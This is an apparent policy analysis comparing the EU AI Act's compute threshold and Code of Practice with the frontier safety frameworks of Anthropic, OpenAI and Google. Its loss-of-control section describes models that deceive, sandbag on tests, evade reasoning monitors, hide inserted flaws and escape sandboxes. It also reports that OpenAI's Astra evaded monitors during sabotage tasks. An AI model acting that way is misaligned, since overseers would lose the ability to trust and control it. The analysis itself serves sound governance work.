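The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. This total, called training compute, is only evidence, because the legal test is about capability. That test concerns how capable the model is in general, while the companies' thresholds concern particular dangerous tasks.

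The main guide to these rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

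A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, recommend for most cases:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

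Here is the calculation for two invented models:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Calculation | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The large model is well over the threshold, and the small one is at little more than a third of it. The formula ignores some details but works well in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues obtained 3.8 × 10^25 with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a fuller calculation, a difference of about 6%. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, which would not move either of the invented models across the threshold.

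Deciding which compute to count is harder. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines include the compute a company uses to generate synthetic training data, even data it later discards. They exclude compute used for failed experiments, for evaluations and for generating publicly available synthetic data.

Under these rules, the small model would exceed the threshold if the company used the large model to generate 10 trillion of the small model's 20 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes only the first two operations per parameter, so the data would take 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for training brings the total to 1.16 × 10^25. The examples below assume that the small model's data came from elsewhere.

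### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Steptoe therefore advises providers to estimate the compute before they start a large training run. Erben and colleagues think that one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, the long first phase of training, a developer would usually be certain that its model will meet the threshold, because nobody commits so much money to computing without a plan. The notification must include the compute estimate and the method used to make it.

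The provider can argue in the notification that its model does not belong in the category, but Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", on the basis of the model's specific characteristics. A provider might submit benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading ones, or use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its compute and other inputs. The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind a successful argument change or turn out to be wrong.

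The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model matches the leading models in capabilities or impact. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider no sooner than six months after the designation, and Article 52 requires the request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

Article 52 ties notification to high-impact capabilities, and exceeding 10^25 FLOP is only one way to establish them. Read literally, it also requires a provider to report a model trained with less compute if it matches the most advanced models, even if the Commission has not designated it. But the Commission's FAQ describes the notification duty only for models that reach the compute threshold, so a provider of a smaller model could easily conclude that it has nothing to report.

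### How a capability trigger works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google instead apply stronger safeguards based on what a model can or might be able to do. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model.

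A model can come under a company's stricter rules before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards on the same basis, and Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness covers models for which Google "cannot rule out" the danger. A company that waited for proof might release a dangerous model in the meantime.

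The companies still need a rule about which models to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as any agent, including one used only internally, that substantially advances the capability frontier. It also covers smaller updates and distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their capabilities increase unexpectedly. None of these conditions includes a threshold for the number of operations used in training.

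### The two models compared

Suppose the large model writes and translates well but is weak at biology, hacking and the other dangerous tasks. Its provider must still notify the Commission and carry out the four duties in Article 55. The provider could try to rebut the presumption, but weakness at dangerous tasks may not be enough if the model otherwise matches the leading models, because systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The provider would have a better case if the model were less capable overall than the leading models, as many models of this size now are.

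Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the same model would go through the automated tests before release. If it scored below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group could conclude that it was neither High nor Critical, and the framework would require no new safeguards. OpenAI would have done some of the evaluation that Article 55 requires, but it would still have to notify the Commission.

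If the small model could guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen, its size would not affect how the three companies classify it. OpenAI would rate it High and could not release it until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. The model would probably also reach Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons and Google's CBRN uplift level 1.

The small model has passed 10^23 FLOP, so under the Act its provider would have the basic duties in Article 53, such as documentation and a copyright policy. Article 55 would apply only if the model had high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated it. Neither is certain, since a model can be excellent at virology and mediocre at most other things. The Commission would also have to learn of the danger, and the provider might never have notified it. So for a time, the company's voluntary policy might require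 safeguards against biological misuse when the Act did not.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the legal definitions, so a small model that met neither California's definition nor the EU's would be subject only to the Preparedness Framework.

### When the duties begin

The Act can apply to a model long before anyone can test it. Suppose a company finalizes its plan for the large model on 1 February 2027, starts pre-training on 15 February and hopes to release the model on 1 September. It knows on 1 February that training will use more than 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February, the day pre-training starts.

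The start date of the other systemic-risk duties is less clear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the guidelines, a general-purpose model's obligations run from the start of pre-training through all later development. But the Commission's FAQ says that after a failed rebuttal, the systemic-risk duties apply from when the model meets the threshold. The large model would meet it about 28% of the way through its training, at 10^25 of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A cautious provider would comply from the start of pre-training, because some of the risks in Article 55 come from development, such as the theft of a half-trained model's weights.

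The last of these dates is the day the company places the model on the market. If the company has signed the Code, it must have finished a full risk assessment by then and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI's duties depend on the results of its tests and forecasts. If a test suggests that a model is High in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse ready before release, and security controls to protect the weights in place during development. If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because such a model might be able to break out of its restrictions.

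If the May test instead suggests that the model is Critical, the company needs safeguards immediately, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI says that models it forecasts will reach Critical should also have additional safeguards during development. The framework could therefore apply before training is complete, but only if someone forecasts the model's capabilities correctly or tests an unfinished version. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected, the Act's compute threshold gives an earlier warning.

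### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. In response, Andrš (2026) warned in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume models used only internally are outside the Act. Companies increasingly use their own models for AI research, so the most capable model at any given time may be unavailable to customers.

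The legal argument for covering these models relies on Recital 97. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and then offers that system or puts it into service. There is an exception for internal use, with three conditions:

- the company uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others;
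- the use does not affect people's rights;
- the model does not have systemic risk.

A model with systemic risk always fails the last condition. On this reading, an AI company cannot avoid Article 55 by letting only its own staff use such a model.

A laboratory could counter that the Act excludes its internal model as a research tool. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the Act covers only models on the EU market. Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and IAPP finds the same exclusion in Article 2(8). The laboratory could also argue that a recital cannot override an article, and that failing to qualify for an exception does not by itself put a model on the market.

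Which argument is stronger probably depends on how the company uses the model. Under the Commission's FAQ, a model counts as on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens European customers' conversations for misuse would fit this description well. A model that only runs experiments on an isolated network in California would not, and it would be hard to argue that it is available on the EU market. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next product falls between these cases.

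OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can cover a model that is not on the market, because it includes significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. But OpenAI decides whether an agent is a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", and no regulator can overrule that decision under a voluntary policy.

### Models that others modify

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further for their own purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the Commission judges this case by case but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the small model and 1.2 × 10^25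 FLOP for the large one, an amount very few companies could afford. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall far below the one-third threshold.

A company that exceeds the threshold usually has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

The one-third test is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a company uses 10^22 FLOP to teach the large model advanced virology and stop it from refusing dangerous requests. This is less than 0.03% of the original compute, so the presumption does not apply, although the model could now be far more dangerous. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the test as an "indicative criterion", which leaves the Commission some room to find a significant change anyway. One of the Joint Research Centre's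 external studies proposes classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour, which would suit this case better.

The one-third test does not apply to the original provider. According to Orrick, the provider's own further training is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. That training still adds to the cumulative total. If the provider of the small model later spent another 7 × 10^24 FLOP on improving its reasoning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^25, and the provider could take on systemic-risk duties for a model that had been on sale for months.

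OpenAI deals with modification mainly before release. Under the Preparedness Framework, it may have to reassess a model if allowing customers to fine-tune it, or publishing its weights, makes the earlier assessment out of date. Its testers are also supposed to imitate what an attacker could do, including fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. This could catch the virology example in advance if the testers thought of it. Once the weights are public, OpenAI's policy cannot restrain the people who change them.

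### The case for a compute trigger

Training compute is the earliest useful sign that a model may be very capable. Erben and colleagues argue that no other measure available before deployment works as well, because larger training runs have consistently produced better models. Larger runs also cost more, so the compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

A second advantage of training compute is that outsiders can check it, using either the formula above or the number and type of chips, how long they ran and how heavily they were used. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two. A difference of that size would leave little doubt that a model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is over the 10^25 threshold, but it could determine whether a model at 8 × 10^24 is counted as over or under. A regulator may also struggle to obtain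 the chip data, since its legal authority to demand records from cloud companies is unclear.

Capability tests are easier to dispute. Experts can disagree about whether a model's score on a biology exam means that it could help a novice build a weapon, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test. Neither problem affects a count of operations. A company under commercial pressure may also interpret an ambiguous test in its own favour, but it has less room to reinterpret how much electricity and hardware it used.

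### The case against it

The most serious objection is that training compute does not predict the abilities that matter most. Erben and colleagues accept that it predicts average performance across many tasks reasonably well, but not performance on any single task. A model's danger often depends on a few skills, such as finding software flaws, which a developer can improve with modest extra training. The AI Office itself called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in a working document quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

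Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less useful every year. If efficiency tripled annually, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, a developer would need only a ninth of the compute for the same result after two years. Abilities that once took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would then take 4 × 10^24, which is close to what the small model used. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, adds distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models to the reasons why compute may soon be a poor guide to risk. The Act's method of counting compute only partly accounts for distillation. A company can count the compute used to generate data with its own large model, but it may have no way of knowing the figure for data from a competitor's closed model.

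Since OpenAI's o1, developers have improved models' answers by letting the models reason longer at run time. This work happens after training, so it does not add to the training compute total. The small model might fail a hacking task in one minute and solve it in ten hours, but its total under the Act would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases. A capability test can detect the difference if the testers give the model enough time.

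Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather than track a fixed level of ability. They would rely on designation to cover dangerous models below the threshold. This division is sensible because a regulator needs some way to decide where to look first. But it makes designation essential, and the Commission can designate a small model only after learning what it can do.

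### Whether the Commission will change the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this by delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without the full legislative procedure. Recital 111, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, also calls for supplementing the threshold with benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

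The EU is under pressure to raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts such as Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP, with a review twice a year. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold annually between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer close to the frontier. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by various dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

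They also considered a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep pace with the industry, but companies planning a model could not be sure which rules would apply to it. The leading laboratories might also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about their largest runs.

The Commission has acknowledged that the compute threshold can cover too many models and also miss capable ones. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models probably exceed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's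 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10^25. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review" but gives no new figure or date.

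Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free the large model from the presumption but would still leave out the small one. Lowering it enough to include the small model would also bring in many older, harmless models. The Commission could address the small model more directly by clarifying when it will designate models based on their capabilities, but LexisNexis reports that the same internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside.

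## Which harms are covered, and how the tiers line up

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess that risk, but it does not list the harms to look for. The Code specifies four systemic risks that a signatory must assess, at a minimum, for every such model, even if it doubts that the model could cause them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover these risks unevenly. Their thresholds are most alike for biological weapons and least alike for manipulation.

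### The four specified risks

In Appendix 1.4 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues define the risks as follows:

- CBRN: the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. It might make such weapons much easier to obtain or much more damaging, at any stage from design to use.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model that improves itself or builds other AI systems.
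- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort behaviour or beliefs strategically. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

These definitions describe outcomes, while the companies' thresholds mostly describe abilities that could lead to them, so one threshold can be relevant to two risks. For example, OpenAI warns in its Preparedness Framework that a model with High hacking ability might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, which would be a step towards loss of control.

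The table shows which thresholds correspond to each risk. The last column covers the document that OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties.

| Specified risk | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Two thresholds, for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons | High and Critical for chemical and biological threats; nuclear and radiological threats are a Research Category | One TCL and one CCL for all CBRN threats | Three tiers; Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical |
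| Cyber offence | None | High and Critical | One CCL | Three tiers; Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| Loss of control | Two thresholds, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated R&D | High and Critical for AI self-improvement; several Research Categories | One TCL for stealth and situational awareness; two CCLs for AI research | Three tiers for autonomy and deception, with new wording |
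| Harmful manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | One exploratory CCL | A short section with no defined tier |

Anthropic's two "None" entries apply only to its voluntary policy. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and has two tiers for manipulation.

### CBRN

The frameworks are most similar on help with known weapons. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's non-novel threshold both concern people with basic technical training, while Google's CBRN levels concern people with "low to medium" resources. A trained microbiologist with a small budget fits Google's description but has more than basic training. A model that helped only people like this could reach Google's threshold without reaching the other two.

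OpenAI and Anthropic also each have a threshold for new weapons. OpenAI's depends on whether the model can help an expert create a threat comparable to the agents that US health authorities place in their most dangerous class, while Anthropic's depends on whether it can replace a leading specialist. A model might give leading virologists ideas they would not have had but be useless to anyone less skilled. OpenAI could rate that model Critical, but it might not reach Anthropic's threshold because it would not replace the specialist. Google has no separate level for experts or new weapons.

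In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI repeats the High threshold almost word for word as Tier 2 and the Critical threshold as Tier 3. Tier 1 is new and covers models that offer little more than a search engine does or that give experts minor help. OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 are more serious than that description suggests. They include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures. Successful troubleshooting is also an example for Tier 2, where the help must enable a novice to create a known threat. To tell the two tiers apart, an evaluator therefore has to judge who could succeed with the model's advice, not just check whether the model troubleshoots.

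Radiological and nuclear weapons get much less attention. Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI again cites the classified knowledge involved, and adds that fissile material is hard to obtain. This is a good reason for having no detailed nuclear tier but a weaker one for having no radiological tier, because a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives requires neither fissile material nor a working bomb design. Google includes both kinds of weapon in its CBRN levels but sets no separate criteria for them. Anthropic covers them only in its compliance framework.

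These gaps may not breach the Code, which treats CBRN as a single risk and does not explicitly require a tier for each kind of weapon. But the tiers must be "appropriate", so the AI Office could still ask why a company's CBRN tiers cover only half of that risk.

The Code also covers accidents, whereas the companies write mainly about attackers. A capability threshold can still help with accidents, because a model that could guide a terrorist through making a pathogen could also lead a careless laboratory to make one, and the company's tests would detect the same ability in either case. But vetting users for bad intentions would do little to prevent such an accident.

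### Cyber offence

OpenAI separates models that can increase the number of attacks (High) from models that can carry out new kinds of attack by themselves (Critical). Google's single threshold does not require the model to act alone, so a model that greatly speeds up skilled human hackers could meet it. It is therefore closer to High than to Critical, and Google has no higher level for a model that needs no human hackers.

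Anthropic's four voluntary thresholds do not include cyberattacks. A model's hacking skill could count toward the threshold for misaligned systems, for example if the model could use it to sabotage an AI company from inside, but a criminal's use of the same skill against a hospital would not count. Anthropic therefore has to meet the Code's requirements on cyberattacks through its compliance framework.

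OpenAI's legal cyber tiers are close to its voluntary thresholds, but there are some differences:

| Legal tier | What the model can do | Relation to the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods | New |
| Tier 2 | Gives small organisations substantial new capability by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Repeats High but adds the reference to small organisations |
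| Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Repeats Critical |

Tier 1 brings back the kind of lowest level that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. It is broad enough to include both looking up a published exploit and advice that helps attackers prolong a campaign against several organisations.

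Tier 2's reference to small organisations could matter in an unusual case. Suppose a model is so expensive to run that only a state's hacking unit can afford it, and it automates much of that unit's work. The model would meet the High threshold, which does not specify who benefits, but it is less clear that it would meet Tier 2. OpenAI may have meant the phrase only to describe the likely users, but a legal tier should make clear whether it is a requirement.

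OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 has the same wording as Critical, so Astra should also be at the highest legal tier. OpenAI's public summary therefore has the same problem as the Preparedness Framework, which is that it contains no cyber tier that Astra has yet to reach. OpenAI may have added one in the full framework that it gives to the AI Office. A fourth tier could, for instance, describe a model that keeps control of a national power grid's computers for weeks while defenders with equally strong AI try to remove it.

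### Loss of control

The companies' thresholds for loss of control depend on three things: how much a model speeds up AI research, how well it can hide what it is doing, and how much people rely on it. All three companies have thresholds based on the first. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for self-improvement, Google's two CCLs for AI research and Anthropic's automated R&D threshold count as loss-of-control thresholds because a model that improves its successors could become too capable for its developers to oversee.

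For the legal document, OpenAI wrote new tiers that combine general ability with deception:

| Legal tier | Ability to work independently | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but well below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting |
| Tier 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
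| Tier 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

In OpenAI's examples of the upper tiers, a Tier 2 model can insert a flaw into software and hide it well enough that an expert reviewer misses it. A Tier 3 model can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people are actively trying to stop it.

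These tiers cover abilities that the Preparedness Framework leaves in its Research Categories, such as undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). In that respect, the legal document goes further than the voluntary one. But its tiers match poorly with the voluntary thresholds for self-improvement. A superhuman AI researcher whose reasoning is completely open to inspection would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework. Under the legal tiers, it would have the independence of Tier 3 but not the stealth, and OpenAI does not specify whether a model needs both to reach that tier.

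OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". This implies that it has settled tiers for self-improvement, but the table in its legal document contains none. It may intend to use its High and Critical tiers for self-improvement, in which case it would have two scales for loss of control and would need a way to combine them.

OpenAI reported that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. "Sometimes" falls short of the reliable evasion in Tier 2, but OpenAI does not specify how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. The safety overview for Astra does not assign it a loss-of-control tier.

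Google and Anthropic would classify a stealthy model differently. Suppose a model is very good at hiding its intentions, is a mediocre researcher, and only answers customers' emails. It could reach Google's stealth TCL if it also understood its situation well enough, but it would not reach Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which requires extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could cross Anthropic's threshold without any change in its abilities if a company let it help train and test its successors.

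Anthropic's threshold could still work as a tier under the Code, because it includes capabilities as well as the model's position. Using it this way would require Anthropic to reassess a model when the model is given a new role or gains new capabilities.

### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI rated its models for persuasion until April 2025. By then, its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI argued that many of the challenges needed society-level solutions. A year later, it brought the subject back in its legal document as one of four systemic risks.

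OpenAI believes monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing the model before release. There is good reason to think so, because a propaganda campaign needs fake accounts, an audience and a way to spread its messages, and a company cannot observe these by testing the model alone. However, monitoring is a safeguard, and the Code also requires a tier for each of the four specified risks.

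The Code requires companies to update their frameworks, so a provisional tier can be valid, and calling a tier "exploratory" does not by itself put a company in breach. Google labels its manipulation CCL exploratory, but the CCL still describes a capability. Google could test for that capability once it had chosen the high-stakes situations and decided how large a change in people's beliefs and behaviour was substantial. If no Gemini model has reached the level, the CCL also gives Google the unreached tier that the Code requires.

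OpenAI's public text does not meet the Code's conditions. It refers to "this risk tier" for manipulation but never gives the description needed to measure a model against that tier. OpenAI also reports that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks. The Code requires an estimate for manipulation too but accepts a rough one, so OpenAI could provide it before the science matures. Its full framework may already contain both the estimate and the tier.

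Where a company has a tier, that tier may cover only part of the risk. Google's level concerns people whose views change "over the course of interactions with the model". Suppose a political group uses a model to write a million posts, each adapted to one voter's fears, and the voters never talk to the model. The Code includes this kind of personalised targeting of a large population, but Google's definition may not. Anthropic's compliance framework fits this case better because its two tiers concern models that help build or run manipulation campaigns.

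### How serious a harm must be

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts severe harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the legal document uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the legal document's financial figure is at least 200 times lower. OpenAI gives that figure as one example of what the definition includes, so it is not a strict minimum.

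The lower figures have little effect on the CBRN and cyber tiers, because OpenAI copied most of the wording for Tiers 2 and 3 from thresholds designed for much larger harms. Suppose a model makes it somewhat easier for a trained chemist to poison a food supply and kill 60 people, but is no use to a novice. The harm falls within OpenAI's legal definition, but the model stays in Tier 1, which covers minor help to experts. OpenAI would have to address the danger in its wider risk assessment, because the model's tier would not reflect it. Google's TCLs cover smaller harms, but only for CBRN and stealth.

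Anthropic's general definition of catastrophic risk is the most demanding. An attack that killed 3,000 people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition but might not count as catastrophic under Anthropic's. Anthropic is more specific about new weapons, for which its benchmark is COVID-19.

The AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues treat the conditions in Article 3(65), including a significant impact on the EU market, as the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. They list speed and irreversibility among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk but are not essential. OpenAI, by contrast, tracks a capability in its Preparedness Framework only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

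A harm that builds up slowly can therefore qualify under the Act without meeting OpenAI's test. Suppose criminals use the most advanced models to run frauds that cost Europeans €50 million every week, or €2.6 billion a year. No single fraud would come near $1 billion, and the authorities could in principle stop the scheme and compensate the victims. But the total could still have a significant impact on the EU market.

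The Act is narrower than the companies' policies in one respect, because it covers only impacts on the EU market. OpenAI, for example, would count a disaster with thousands of deaths anywhere in the world. This difference rarely matters, since a model that enables such a disaster elsewhere could usually enable one in Europe too.

### Risks with no tier

Signatories must include the four specified risks in their list and also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 of the Code gives many examples, including risks to mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and the environment. It also mentions concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

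The company decides which of these risks are systemic for its model. It must assess those the same way as the four specified risks, except that it may use other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk. If it reasonably concludes that a risk is not systemic, it does not need a tier for that risk.

None of the three companies' current public frameworks has a tier dedicated to any of these additional risks. OpenAI and Google both describe a broad search for risks and end up with essentially the four areas that the Code makes compulsory. The published documents do not show whether they examined the other risks and had good reasons to reject them, or stopped at the minimum. The Code requires each company to describe its search in the Model Report, so the AI Office should be able to find out.

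A company would have a reasonable legal argument for leaving out some of the risks. Systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a small, old image generator can produce fake intimate pictures, and a simple scoring program can discriminate against job applicants. The argument is weaker for mental health, because a model that can hold long, emotionally convincing conversations may affect vulnerable people in ways that a weaker chatbot cannot, and the number of people it reaches adds to the risk.

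Some existing tiers cover parts of these broader risks. The CBRN tiers protect public health against engineered pandemics. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns fields where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even their own chief executives from using such models to cause a catastrophe, which addresses one form of concentrated power. Coverage of fundamental rights depends heavily on the manipulation tier, because the Code's definition of manipulation includes exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. OpenAI has no public manipulation tier, so its coverage of fundamental rights also has a gap.

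The companies have safeguards for harms outside their tiers. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and Google to its wider responsibility practices. OpenAI reported that, for users under 18, Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor. But these safeguards have no preset level at which the company must do more.

Capability tiers would be a poor way to set that level for mental health, because the harm depends largely on how a model behaves and how many people use it. A company could instead limit how often its model reinforces a user's delusions, for example to one in 1,000 long conversations with vulnerable people. At 100 million such conversations a year, that limit would still allow 100,000 harmful ones, so the company would have to tighten it as the number of users grew.

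## What counts as evidence that a tier has or has not been reached

Companies usually rely on indirect evidence, such as exam scores, simulated attacks and expert opinion, to decide whether a model has reached a tier. The Code has detailed rules about the quality of this evidence, but none about how sure a company must be before it concludes that a model is below a tier.

### The Code's standard for tests

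For a full risk assessment, Samwald and colleagues require evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that they must have three qualities:

- Internal validity: the result is accurate for the test setting. A company can support this with a large enough sample, by repeating the test under different conditions, and by keeping the test questions out of the training data.
- External validity: the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. The company can support this by documenting how the test differs from the real world.
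- Reproducibility: other researchers could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A test can be strong in one respect and weak in another. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. But with so few results, scores are imprecise. If a model answered 14 of 21 yes-or-no questions correctly, it would score 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 83%. Turner also describes a laboratory test by Sequitur Research, in which the model works in a simulation with three harmless organisms. A good result would leave open whether the model could do the same with real equipment and a dangerous pathogen.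 OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

Testers must also bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the testers allowed it only ten minutes, provided no tools and used a version that refuses such requests. The Code requires testers to be at least as capable of elicitation as the attackers in the company's risk scenarios, and to match the tools that customers are likely to use. If the company expects criminals to fine-tune the model, its testers should be able to fine-tune it at least as well. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

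The company then has to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Suppose it expects ten groups a year to attempt a serious attack with the model's help, its safeguards to stop 95% of them, and a tenth of the rest to succeed. That gives 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If the safeguards stopped only 80%, there would be one successful attack every five years, even though the model's test scores were the same. The Code also accepts estimates in words, which are easier to defend but harder to check.

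None of this settles how much doubt is tolerable. One company might be 60% confident that its model is below a tier and another 99% confident, and both could report that their models have not reached it. The Code's safety margin should make the first company more cautious about accepting the risk, but the company chooses its own margin.

### Independent evaluators

Outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment. Samwald and colleagues define them as independent if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and reach their conclusions free from its control. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time.

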